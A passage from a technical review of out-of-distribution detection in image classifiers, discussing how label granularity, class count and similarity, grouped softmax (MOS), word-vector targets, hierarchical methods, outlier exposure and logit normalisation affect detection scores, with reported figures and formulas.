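| Energy | 86.4% | 88.8% | 79.5% | 83.6% | 56.5% | 85.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 88.0% | 53.9% | 82.7% | 90.3% | 73.7% | 83.9% |

ODIN detected Quickdraw, a style absent from training, with an AUROC of 93.8% on a classifier trained to recognise objects. Such a classifier should ignore style, because style does not change which object a picture shows, but Long and colleagues explain that a change of style can also alter the features that identify an object. The classifier was right about only 14.5% of Quickdraw images, compared with 69.4% of images in familiar styles. When clip art was the absent style, accuracy was 61.7% on clip art and 70.8% on familiar styles, and MSP detected clip art at close to chance level.

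This explanation is plausible and agrees with Dietterich and Guyer's view that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features. A line drawing of a dog has no fur texture. But Long and colleagues did not measure S in these networks. They inferred from the accuracy and detection results that the shift to Quickdraw lies partly within S, so the theory could not have predicted the result from the labels alone. The same problem arises with ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, which MSP detected with an AUROC of 80.7% on a standard ResNet-50. Long and colleagues suggest that training may have brought unintended factors into S.

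In the clip art results, nearest neighbours reached 73.7% on the object classifier and MSP reached 53.0%, so the features still contained information about style that the top probability hardly reflected.

Labels that match the shift do not guarantee detection either. With style labels, the nearest-neighbour detector averaged 53.9% on Quickdraw, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points across three training runs. Long and colleagues suggest that the new style was close to known styles in the feature space, and see this as a weakness of distance-based detectors when features are organised by style. However, the weakness did not appear with every new style, since the nearest-neighbour detector was the best of the ten post-hoc detectors on infographics and among the best on clip art. ODIN did worse on infographics with style labels than with object labels.

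### Dog breeds

To test the effect of label granularity, Long and colleagues trained networks on 100 of the dog classes in ImageNet-1K and held out another 26 as OOD. One network had a single label for all 100 breeds, plus 99 non-dog classes. Another had a separate label for each breed and no other classes.

| Score | Unseen breeds: one dog label | Unseen breeds: 100 breed labels | Non-dogs: one dog label | Non-dogs: 100 breed labels |
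|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.4% | 74.0% | 81.1% | 95.2% |
| Energy | 52.2% | 76.2% | 80.7% | 97.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 50.3% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 98.0% |

With one dog label, none of the 15 detectors exceeded 53.0% on unseen breeds. The result held across different breed splits and training runs. Over three random splits, MSP averaged 50.1% with one label and 73.9% with separate labels. Over nine training runs on the original split, the averages were 51.6% and 73.9%. Both networks were tested on the same images, but their training images differed because only one was trained on non-dogs.

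The comparison for non-dogs is much weaker evidence about the effect of labels, because the ID data changed as well. For the network with breed labels, every ID image was a dog and every OOD image was something else. The other network had to separate 20 new classes from 99 other non-dog classes as well as from dogs, which is a harder task regardless of the labels.

Long and colleagues also merged ImageNet-1K classes that share a parent category, while keeping all the images. On every OOD dataset, the best AUROC among the detectors fell, and a linear probe separated ID from OOD features less accurately. Merging also reduces the number of classes, so this test cannot separate the effect of granularity from that of class count.

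These limits matter in practice because many real problems involve unknown classes that look very similar to known ones, while most earlier studies tested unknown classes that looked very different (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024, *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*).

### Whether the ignored differences disappear

An AUROC near 50% could mean that the features contain no trace of the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, or that the detectors cannot use the trace that remains. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found a clear case of the second in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023). They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and trained a network on the five labels until its features appeared to have collapsed to a single point per label. They could still recover the original ten classes by clustering the features without labels.

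The remaining variation was small, so larger differences between the five labels could easily hide it in a distance computed over all features. The experiment also does not show that a network would place an unseen class in its own cluster, because both members of each pair were in the training data.

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that training image networks to classify one property, such as shape, suppressed but did not eliminate information about another, such as texture, that varied independently of the label. A decoder could still identify the irrelevant property from the trained network's activations with better-than-chance accuracy, but less accurately than from an untrained network's. Its accuracy fell from layer to layer, so the loss would most affect detectors that use only the last hidden layer.

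*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) makes the strongest claim that domain information is lost completely. It considers classifiers trained on a single domain, such as satellite images from one sensor. Whatever distinguishes satellite images from other pictures is the same for every class, so it does not help predict the label. The paper proves that if training keeps only the information needed for the labels, the features contain no information about the domain. If this were true of real networks, a detector using their features could not recognise an image from another domain by its domain.

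In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested a milder version on eight such datasets, including tissue samples, satellite images and food photographs. They held out about a third of the classes in each and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the rest. The network had 2,048 features, but in six datasets their effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably, was close to the number of training classes.

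Their theory predicts that distance and output scores fail if ID and OOD features are similar within the class subspace and both vary little outside it. The second condition did not fully hold, because in 38 of 40 train–test splits, OOD features had a larger component outside the subspace than ID features, on average. Consistent with this, detection of other domains worked quite well, with an average AUROC of 91.2% for Mahalanobis distance and 81.0% for MSP. Held-out classes from the same domain were harder to detect, with averages of 72.4% and 73.0%, respectively. The networks started from ImageNet weights, which may have preserved some sensitivity to unfamiliar domains.

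### When labels help at all

The alternative to choosing better labels is to train without any. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) compares training with and without labels mathematically. It represents the training images and their altered copies, such as crops and blurred versions, as points in a graph. Without labels, the strength of the link between two points is the probability that both come from the same original image. Labels add links between images of the same class. The features come from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of link strengths, which place strongly linked points close together. An OOD image gets its features from its links to the ID images.

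Du and colleagues then ask how well a linear classifier could separate ID from OOD features. They derive a lower limit on the benefit of labels that is proportional to

[1 + B(2N² − A)] · Q.

N is the number of ID points, and A is the sum of squared link strengths among them without labels. B is the same sum for links between OOD and ID points, and Q measures how strongly ID points connect to the labelled classes. A is always below 2N², so the limit rises with B. Labels should therefore help most with near-OOD inputs. If the known classes are two cat breeds, labelling them separately should help more with detecting a third breed than with detecting dogs, which may be easy to separate from the cats even without labels.

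The theorem's "benefit" is the difference between two upper bounds on the error, so it does not guarantee that the error itself falls. The theorem also requires a large gap between the leading eigenvalues and the rest. It compares using labels with using none, so it does not show whether one way of labelling is better than another.

To test the prediction, Du and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with and without labels. They then trained a linear classifier to separate ID features from those of 300,000 random images, and tested it on other OOD datasets. Labels raised AUROC by 12.3 points for CIFAR-10, the near-OOD dataset, to 67.7%, and by about 6 points for far-OOD data. But they lowered FPR95 by only 3.5 points for CIFAR-10, compared with an average of 7.4 points for the five far-OOD datasets, so whether labels help most with near-OOD inputs depends on the metric.

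Training without labels can also leave a detector unable to recognise some OOD inputs. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that if the training task is independent of the property that defines the classes, and the network keeps only the information that task requires, its features contain no information about the classes. In their example, a network trained without labels on faces learned features that depended little on the eyebrows and mouth and were of little use for detecting new facial expressions. They propose testing for this failure by randomly splitting the classes of one dataset into in-distribution and OOD classes, much as open-set studies do, because tests that use a different dataset as OOD can miss it.

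In their study of eight single-domain datasets, Yang, Kar and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to DINOv2, an image network trained without labels on varied images, without adapting it to the ID classes. Its average AUROC was 99.6% for images from other domains, compared with 91.2% for the ResNet-50 trained on the labels. For held-out classes from the same domain, DINOv2 averaged 62.3% and the ResNet-50 averaged 72.4%.

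## The number of classes and their similarity

Finer labels can give a classifier features it would otherwise lack, as the dog-breed experiment showed. But they also give it more classes that look alike, which makes the top probability a less reliable sign of whether an input is in-distribution.

### How similar classes share the probability

Suppose the top logit leads every other logit by 5. Each of the other classes then adds exp(−5) = 0.0067 to the sum in the MSP formula, so

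MSP = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) × 0.0067).

When the largest logit exceeds each of the others by 5, its softmax probability is 0.94 with 10 classes and 0.13 with 1,000. To reach 0.94 with 1,000 classes, the gap would have to grow to 9.7.

Similar classes make detection with MSP worse because they lower MSP for some ID inputs and not for others. In the earlier four-class example, three similar classes shared the ID image's probability, so MSP ranked it below the OOD image, while MaxLogit ranked the pair correctly. Lower probabilities alone do not make detection worse. If every input had one leading logit and its other logits were all equal, MSP would rank inputs by the size of the lead, regardless of the number of classes.

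The number of classes can affect MaxLogit because training adjusts the logits through the softmax. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that it has no effect because logits are not normalised, but their argument holds only for a fixed set of logits. When the correct class's logit is 5 higher than every other logit, the training loss is 0.06 with 10 classes and 2.0 with 1,000. Widening this lead therefore reduces the loss much more with 1,000 classes. Training can widen it by raising the top logit, lowering the others, or both, and MaxLogit depends on the number of classes to the extent that training raises the top logit.

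### MaxLogit and KL matching

Hendrycks and colleagues compared MaxLogit with MSP on ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K and on Places365. Places365 has 365 scene classes and is used here as ID data. The CIFAR-10 figures come from a smaller network tested on different OOD datasets.

| ID data | Classes | MSP | MaxLogit | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.08% | 90.22% | – |
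| Places365 | 365 | 76.0% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 85.2% | 87.2% | 88.7% |

MaxLogit's lead over MSP in average AUROC grew from 0.14 points on CIFAR-10 to 9.8 on Places365, but was only 2.0 on ImageNet-1K, which has the most classes. The ImageNet-1K lead is based on an MSP average of 85.2%, but the separate MSP results average 83.8%, so the lead may have been closer to 3.4 points. Much of the gain on Places365 came from computer-generated images of blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. Against photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, it rose only from 61% to 64%.

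Later comparisons on ImageNet-1K are less favourable to MaxLogit. In the LogitGap comparison described earlier, it was 0.3 points behind MSP. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2023) reports an average AUROC of 73.0% for MaxLogit and 78.3% for MSP across 14 OOD datasets. Its experiments kept a pre-trained BiT network fixed and trained only the final layers. Differences in that training may explain part of the disagreement, since they can change the level of the logits.

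KL matching, also from Hendrycks and colleagues, keeps the probabilities but allows for look-alikes. It first averages the probabilities over all validation images that the classifier assigns to class k, which gives a template d_k of how probability usually spreads for that class. An image with probabilities p then gets the score

−min_k (sum over classes i of p_i log(p_i / d_k,i)).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when p equals the template and positive otherwise. Suppose the template for husky is 0.50 husky, 0.40 malamute, 0.09 wolf and 0.01 teapot. An image with exactly these probabilities scores 0, the highest possible value. Swapping the probabilities for malamute and teapot lowers the score to −1.44, provided that no other template is closer, but leaves MSP at 0.50.

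Yang and colleagues point out that the computation for KL matching grows with the square of the number of classes, because it compares all K probabilities with all K templates. They also warn against building the templates from the ID images used in the test, because if there were only one image per class, each image would match its own template perfectly. When they built the templates from training images, KL matching had an average AUROC of 78.9%, only slightly above MSP's.

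MaxLogit has a clearer advantage when an image can have several correct labels. If a photograph shows a person, a dog and a bicycle, and all three logits are high and equal, softmax gives each label at most a third of the probability. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, two collections of such photographs, and used images from 20 unrelated classes, such as dolphins and croissants, as OOD inputs. MaxLogit reached an AUROC of 90.9% on PASCAL VOC and 90.3% on MS-COCO. Local outlier factor reached 68.4% and 70.2%, and the average logit reached 47.9% and 55.5%. On MS-COCO, applying softmax to the logits and using MSP lowered AUROC by 19.6 points.

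### What else changes when classes are added

*MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) tested the effect of class count directly, using random subsets of the ImageNet-1K classes with 700 training images per class. MSP's average FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with all 1,000.

Among these classifiers, those with more classes also had classes that were more similar to each other. A random set of 50 ImageNet classes contains about six kinds of dog, while the full set has more than 120. A larger set of classes also covers more of the visual world, so an OOD image is more likely to resemble one of them. Classification becomes harder too, so more ID images get a low top probability.

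In the first experiment, the training set also grew with the number of classes, from 35,000 images to 700,000. When Huang and Li fixed the total at 35,000, detection deteriorated even more. On iNaturalist, MSP's FPR95 rose by 56.7 points between 50 and 1,000 classes, compared with 42.3 points in the first experiment. But fixing the total reduced the number of images per class from 700 to 35, which could also have hurt detection. Neither experiment varies the similarity of the classes while holding their number fixed, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

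Huang and Li's networks had been pre-trained on all of ImageNet-1K. Even the 50-class classifier could therefore use features learned from 1,000 classes, so the increase in FPR95 probably reflects the output layer more than the features. If so, it does not contradict Long and colleagues' finding that merging ImageNet classes made detection worse. Merging changed what the network learned to distinguish, while Huang and Li mostly changed how many classes shared the probability.

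Having few classes does not guarantee easy detection. Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues, in *COOD*, tested three classifiers of wildlife photographs on ImageNet pictures that contain no organisms. They set each threshold to reject 1% of correctly classified ID images. MSP detected 19.3% of the OOD pictures for the classifier with 8 broad classes, 55.3% for the one with 972 classes of Norwegian vertebrates, and 54.3% for the one with 8,142 species. They suggest that the broad classes covered such varied pictures that more of the ImageNet pictures resembled them. The classifiers also differed in network and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of class count.

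*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compares brain-signal classifiers trained on two classes with ones trained on three. The difference was significant for the energy score on two of three datasets, but in opposite directions. On the third, it was not significant for any detector.

### Why more classes can weaken a distance score

Distance scores also get worse with more classes, so the spread of probability over those classes cannot be the whole explanation. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) compares CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers on the same six OOD datasets. Average FPR95 rose from 51.0% with CIFAR-10 to 80.4% with CIFAR-100 for MSP, and from 37.0% to 57.0% for Mahalanobis distance. The CIFAR-100 classifier was also much less accurate, with an error rate of 24.0% compared with 5.2%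 for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

Morteza and Li analyse a score that adds up the evidence from every class:

GEM = log(exp(−D_1/2) + … + exp(−D_K/2)),

where D_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class c. If the classes are Gaussian, equally common and share one covariance matrix, this equals the log density of the ID data plus a constant. In practice it behaves almost exactly like ordinary Mahalanobis distance, with the same average FPR95 of 57.0% on CIFAR-100, because the nearest class dominates the sum.

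The theorem concerns the sum before the logarithm. It assumes that all distributions are Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction. The OOD mean is at the origin, and the K class means are at distance r from it in mutually perpendicular directions, so any two class means are √2·r apart. Let A(d) be the average contribution of a class to the score of inputs from a distribution whose mean is at distance d from the class mean.

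- An ID input gets A(0) from its own class and A(√2·r) from each of the other K − 1 classes.
- An OOD input gets A(r) from each of the K classes.

The average ID score minus the average OOD score is therefore

A(0) − A(r) − (K − 1)(A(r) − A(√2·r)).

A(d) falls as the distance d grows, so A(r) is larger than A(√2·r), and each added class reduces the average in-distribution score minus the average OOD score. In this setting, A(d) is proportional to exp(−d²/4). For r = 2 and K classes, the difference is 0.63 − 0.23(K − 1) in units of A(0). It is positive with three classes and negative with four or more, which means OOD inputs then score higher on average.

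The result holds only if the OOD inputs are closer to the class means than the class means are to each other. If the OOD mean were more than √2·r from every class mean, each added class would increase the difference instead.

Morteza and Li also ran a simulation with 512 features and r = 10, in which FPR95 rose as the number of classes grew from 10 to 100. A likely reason is that with more class means, an OOD input has more chances to fall near one. In this set-up, the average squared distance from an OOD input to the nearest class mean is about 581 with 10 classes and 562 with 100, while for ID inputs it stays at about 512. This reasoning applies to any score based on the nearest class. The theorem does not explain the increase, because at r = 10 each class changes the average difference by only about one part in 100 billion.

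### Grouping similar classes

Huang and Li's method, MOS, reduces the effect of look-alikes by testing whether an image belongs to a group of related classes. It divides the 1,000 ImageNet classes into eight groups from ImageNet's own hierarchy, such as animals, plants and artefacts, and gives each group a separate softmax with an extra output, "others".

A training image of a husky has the target "husky" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven. The loss is the sum of the eight cross-entropies. Each image thus serves as an outlier for the groups to which it does not belong, and training needs no OOD data. The score, minimum others score, is

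MOS = −min_k p_k(others),

where p_k(others) is the probability of "others" in group k.

Within a group, the probabilities of the known classes and "others" sum to 1. If five breeds each get 0.19, "others" gets 0.05 and the score is −0.05, the same as if one breed had 0.95. The MOS score therefore doesn't depend on how probability is divided among the known classes in a group. An OOD image that gets at least 0.80 for "others" in every group scores −0.80 or lower.

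MOS needs a new final layer, so it is not post-hoc in the strict sense, but Huang and Li left the rest of their BiT network unchanged. Accuracy was 75.16%, compared with 75.20% for ordinary softmax. They tested on iNaturalist, Textures and two sets of scenes, with these averages:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | Minutes for 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.29% | 76.96% | 3.1 |
| ODIN | 82.56% | 72.99% | 23.6 |
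| Mahalanobis | 62.02% | 81.69% | 145.4 |
| Energy | 82.74% | 71.03% | 3.1 |
| KL matching | 83.82% | 54.30% | 20.6 |
| MOS | 90.11% | 39.97% | 3.2 |

MOS was also less sensitive than MSP to the number of classes. When the number of classes increased from 50 to 1,000, the FPR95 of MOS on iNaturalist rose by 4.8 points, about a ninth of the increase for MSP.

Huang and Li tested how much the choice of groups matters by comparing ImageNet's hierarchy with two alternatives, clustering the classes by their average features and assigning them to groups at random. With eight groups, average FPR95 was 40.0% for the hierarchy, 58.8% for clusters and 68.3% for random groups. Even random groups did better than MSP, so some of the gain comes from the "others" outputs and the way they are trained, but grouping related classes adds much more. When breeds of dog are scattered over all eight groups, the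 classifier has to separate each group's dogs from those in the other seven, which is about as hard as telling the breeds apart.

The size of the groups also affects how well MOS works. Its FPR95 was 52.8% with two groups from the hierarchy, between 40% and 42% with three to 36 groups, and 81.4% with 789 groups. With 789, most groups contain one or two classes, and MOS does worse than MSP.

The way MOS learns "others" suggests a weakness. For the animal group, the training outliers are plants, artefacts and other non-animals, so nothing teaches the network to place an unknown animal in "others". The results of Yang and colleagues largely fit this. They reproduced the original figures closely, with an average AUROC of 89.6% on the same four datasets, and then added ten groups of species absent from ImageNet. These are some of the AUROCs:

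| OOD data | MSP | MOS |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 88.5% | 98.0% |
| Fungi | 73.4% | 93.1% |
| Molluscs | 69.5% | 75.7% |
| Insects | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Fish | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Arachnids | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Mammals | 77.5% | 66.9% |
| Amphibians | 75.0% | 59.1% |

ImageNet-1K has hundreds of animal classes but very few plant or fungus classes. MOS improved most over MSP on test images with few close relatives among the training classes, and did worse than MSP on four of the six kinds of animal. The iNaturalist images in the original test were all plants, which favoured MOS. Across all 14 datasets, MOS still averaged higher than MSP, at 82.4% compared with 78.3%.

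### Word vectors as targets

Another way to tell a classifier which classes are related is to change its targets. Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, replaced the class outputs with word vectors. These are lists of numbers learned from large collections of text, in which words with similar meanings have similar vectors. The network learns to output the vector of the label's name, and its loss is the cosine distance

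(1 − cosine of the angle between output and target) / 2.

An output halfway between "cat" and "dog" is fairly close to both targets, so the loss is lower for an output between two related classes than for one between two unrelated classes. The full model predicts five vectors per label, from five sets of word vectors, and chooses the class with the smallest total distance.

The detection score is the sum of the squared lengths of the output vectors. The loss depends only on the vectors' directions, so nothing in training directly requires familiar inputs to produce long vectors. Shalev and colleagues justify the score by observing that the vectors were shorter for OOD inputs and for misclassified ones.

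They tested the method on images and on Google's Speech Commands, a collection of short recordings of single words. For speech, they trained on 23 words and held out seven, including "bed", "four" and "zero". AUROC was as follows:

| ID data | OOD data | MSP | ODIN | Five word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97.2% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 91.3% | 90.4% | 96.1% |
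| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.8% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 74.1% | 79.9% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 80.4% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 78.0% | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| 23 spoken words | 7 other words | 82.7% | 85.5% | 86.9% |

Word vectors should help most when there are many related classes, but the method lost two of its three tests on CIFAR-100. Shalev and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the datasets. Both CIFAR datasets contain trucks, for example, and the network labelled 56% of LSUN's bedrooms as "bed". But overlap lowers the score of any good detector and does not explain why MSP did better on the same images.

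It is also unclear how much the words' meanings contribute. In the speech test, "four" is close to other numbers in meaning but not in sound, so the vectors do not reflect which recordings sound alike. The method still beat MSP by 4.2 points. Training with random vectors as targets would show whether meaning matters, but Shalev and colleagues left that for future work.

### Fine-grained and hierarchical labels

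When the known classes are species or models of aircraft, the likeliest unknown input is a close relative of one of them. Fleischmann, Bennette and Inkawhich (2023), in *Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection*, measured how detection depends on how close the relative is. They used photographs of 102 aircraft variants and held out classes at three levels. A ResNet-50 with MSP gave these averages over four splits:

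| Held out | Example | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | All de Havilland aircraft | 89.1% | 32.6% |
| Family | All Airbus A340s | 88.4% | 38.9% |
| Variant | Boeing 737-400 | 75.4% | 68.3% |

The classifier had learned to distinguish individual variants, so it had features for fine differences. It still had trouble detecting an unseen variant of a known family. Its AUROC was close to the 74.0% that Long and colleagues found for unseen dog breeds with breed labels.

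Species recognition shows the same pattern. Hogeweg and colleagues found that, with their 972-class vertebrate classifier, MSP detected 57.7% of Norwegian animals other than vertebrates but only 28.7% of vertebrates from outside Norway. Their own detector, COOD, feeds 19 scores into a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. One score measures the distance in the tree of life between the class the network predicts and the most common class among the nearest training images, so a disagreement between a bird and a plant counts for much more than one between two related birds.

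COOD detected 91.3% of the non-vertebrates and 65.7% of the foreign vertebrates. It had an advantage over MSP because Hogeweg and colleagues trained the forest on OOD images from the same collections as the test images. The result for foreign vertebrates is based on only 230 images.

Where a hierarchy exists, a detector can do more than reject an unknown species. It can report "an unknown kind of dog", for example. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025), in *ProHOC*, add an "unknown" option below every internal node of the hierarchy and train a separate network for each level, using only ID data. At a node c, the weight of the unknown option is

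s(c) = H(c) + 1 − (total probability of the known children of c).

The probabilities come from the network one level below c. H(c) is the entropy of the children's probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. Dividing s(c) and the children's probabilities by their sum turns them into a distribution. Multiplying these probabilities along the path from the root gives the probability of each final answer.

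Suppose the hierarchy has only dogs and cats at the first level, and huskies and beagles below dogs. For an unseen breed, the first network gives 0.95 to dog and 0.05 to cat, and the second gives 0.45 to husky, 0.40 to beagle and 0.15 to breeds of cat.

1. At the root, no probability is left over and the entropy is 0.20, so dog gets 0.95/1.20 = 0.79.
2. Below dog, the weight of the unknown option is 0.69 + 0.15 = 0.84, so it gets 0.84/(0.84 + 0.85) = 0.50.
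3. "Unknown dog" has a probability of 0.79 × 0.50 = 0.39, compared with 0.21 for husky and 0.19 for beagle.

ProHOC chooses the answer with the fewest expected steps in the hierarchy between it and the correct answer, so it penalises a wrong answer less when it is closer to the correct one. Wallin and colleagues report that ProHOC outperforms an earlier hierarchical method on aircraft, species and ImageNet classes. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) addresses the same task of assigning unknown inputs to internal nodes.

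MOS ignores how probability is spread among the classes within a group, because a husky may resemble several breeds even when huskies were in the training data. ProHOC treats a wide spread as evidence of an unknown breed. Each approach is right for some inputs, but if a blurred husky and an unseen breed produce the same probabilities, no rule based on those probabilities alone can separate them.

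One response is to give the classifier examples of close relatives during training. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for insects. Because unknown species often lie close to one particular known species, CUBE learns a separate boundary around each known species, using additional species as examples of what lies outside. It was tested on Open-Insect, a benchmark that, according to *TerraIncognita* (2025), divides known from unknown species by geography and includes insects that scientists have probably not yet described. On the Central American part of the benchmark, CUBE reached a mean AUROC of 98.4% and classified 95.2% of the known insects correctly. This is far above the figures for unseen aircraft variants and dog breeds, but those detectors had no related classes outside the known ones to learn from.

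## Training a classifier to make detection easier

CUBE could learn boundaries around the known insects because its training data included other species. Classifiers can also be trained with less closely related outliers, with artificial outliers, or with a modified loss and no outliers. These methods are not post-hoc, but most still use an ordinary score after training, such as MSP or the distance to the nearest training examples. They differ mainly in what they assume about unknown inputs.

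### Low confidence on generated outliers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, an earlier paper by the group behind the Mahalanobis detector, added a second term to the usual loss:

loss = average over ID inputs of (−log p_y) + β · average over outliers of KL(uniform, p).

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class, β is a weight, and "uniform" means a probability of 1/K for each class. With ten classes, an outlier with a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others adds 1.85 to the average, and one with equal probabilities adds 0. The gradient with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − 1/K, so training lowers the logits of classes with probabilities above 1/K and raises the others until all the logits are equal.

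Lee and colleagues argue that outliers are most useful when they lie close to the training data. In a two-dimensional example, they drew 100 outliers from either a large square or a smaller one around the two known classes. The classifier remained overconfident near the known classes when the outliers came from the large square. When they came from the smaller one, it was confident only on the known classes, and its confidence stayed low even far outside that square. The method therefore relies on low confidence at the edge of the ID data extending to everything beyond it.

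They made such outliers for images by training a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator's loss is low when the discriminator classifies the generated images as real and the classifier gives every class nearly the same probability. Together, these conditions favour images at the edge of the ID data. Training alternates between the discriminator, the generator and the classifier.

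The FPR95 of MSP fell from 86.0% to 60.9% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against LSUN's scenes, and from 53.7% to 1.1% for an SVHN classifier. However, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was an unusually weak baseline, with an AUROC of 40.7% on LSUN, where guessing would give 50%. Lee and colleagues also tuned β and other settings on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reran the method with default settings and a single network for all OOD datasets. Training with GAN-generated outliers raised average AUROC for CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same network on real outliers then raised it to 97.2%.

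### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues' outlier exposure uses almost the same loss. Its second term is the cross-entropy −(log p_1 + … + log p_K)/K, which differs from the KL divergence only by the constant log K and so has the same gradient. The new element is a large and varied collection of real outliers.

Variety in the training outliers matters because a network trained on a narrow set can learn to recognise only that set. When Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN images as outliers, AUROC against SVHN rose from 46.6% to 99.9%, but AUROC against LSUN fell from 40.7% to 34.8%.

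Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, for the CIFAR classifiers. For Places365, they used ImageNet images from about 22,000 classes, without those in ImageNet-1K. For text, they used sentences from Wikipedia. Average AUROC for MSP was as follows:

| ID data | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
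| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups (posts on 20 topics) | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| SST (film reviews) | 61.6% | 89.3% |

They did not tune the method on the test datasets, and they removed all CIFAR images from the outliers. But the tiny images probably still show many of the same kinds of object as some test sets, so some "unknown" classes may not have been new to the network.

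Outlier exposure assumes that what separates the ID data from the outliers also separates the ID data from other unknown inputs. This can hold even when the outliers look quite different from those unknown inputs. For example, an SVHN classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers got better at detecting street-sign letters and emojis.

The outliers need to be varied. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved at detection with CIFAR-10 as outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues gradually increased the number of CIFAR-100 classes used as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. AUPR, with OOD as the positive class, rose from 78.5% with ten outlier classes to 85.1% with 30, and further classes made little difference. Outliers made by adding noise to ID images did not help, because the network memorised the noise pattern.

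Giving more weight to outliers that were difficult for the network improved detection of the hardest unknown inputs but made detection of noise slightly worse. This counts against the idea that low confidence near the in-distribution data automatically extends to inputs farther away.

Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using TIN-597, a set of ImageNet pictures, as outliers. Detection improved for most datasets with unknown classes, but not for MNIST's digits, which look very different from the outliers. The classifier also became less accurate than with ordinary training, by over 10% on images with covariate shift. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to training the network to be unsure about a large set of inputs, some of which may resemble altered images of known classes.

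Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight of the outlier term so that classification accuracy barely changed. Accuracy may still drop under covariate shift, so anyone using outlier exposure needs to measure accuracy on shifted data as well as detection.

### An extra class for unknown inputs

Outliers can also be labelled as an extra class, K + 1. The network then has K + 1 logits and is trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and the probability of the extra class is the OOD score. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) argues for this approach because it adds no hyperparameters to the loss, and reports that it often beats more complicated methods. But in experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, even with outlier exposure, classifiers with an extra class detected OOD inputs less well than classifiers trained to give all classes equal probability on outliers.

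An extra class for outliers relies on unknown inputs sharing features with the training outliers, because its logit rises only when an input's features match the weight vector learned from those outliers. The network can still assign an unknown input to a known class if the input shares more features with that class.

Li and colleagues showed this with a network trained on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in the extra class. They tested it on the other 96 classes. The extra class worked for detecting bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

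The experiment used only two outlier classes, so it provides little evidence about a collection with thousands. It does show that an extra class does not reliably detect unknown inputs that are more like the known classes than the outliers. MOS, which has an "others" output for each group of known classes, was similarly weak at detecting unfamiliar animals.

### Normalising the logits

*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) changes the loss without using outliers. Its motivation is that cross-entropy can keep falling after the network labels an input correctly. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give the first class a probability of 0.67 and, if it is the correct one, a loss of 0.41. Doubling them to (4, 2, 0) raises the probability to 0.87 and lowers the loss to 0.14 without changing the logit vector's direction. As a CIFAR-10 classifier trained,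 its logit vectors grew longer for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, which made it overconfident on both.

LogitNorm removes this incentive by dividing the logits by their length, ‖z‖, before computing the loss:

loss = −log [exp(z_y/(τ‖z‖)) / (exp(z_1/(τ‖z‖)) + … + exp(z_K/(τ‖z‖)))].

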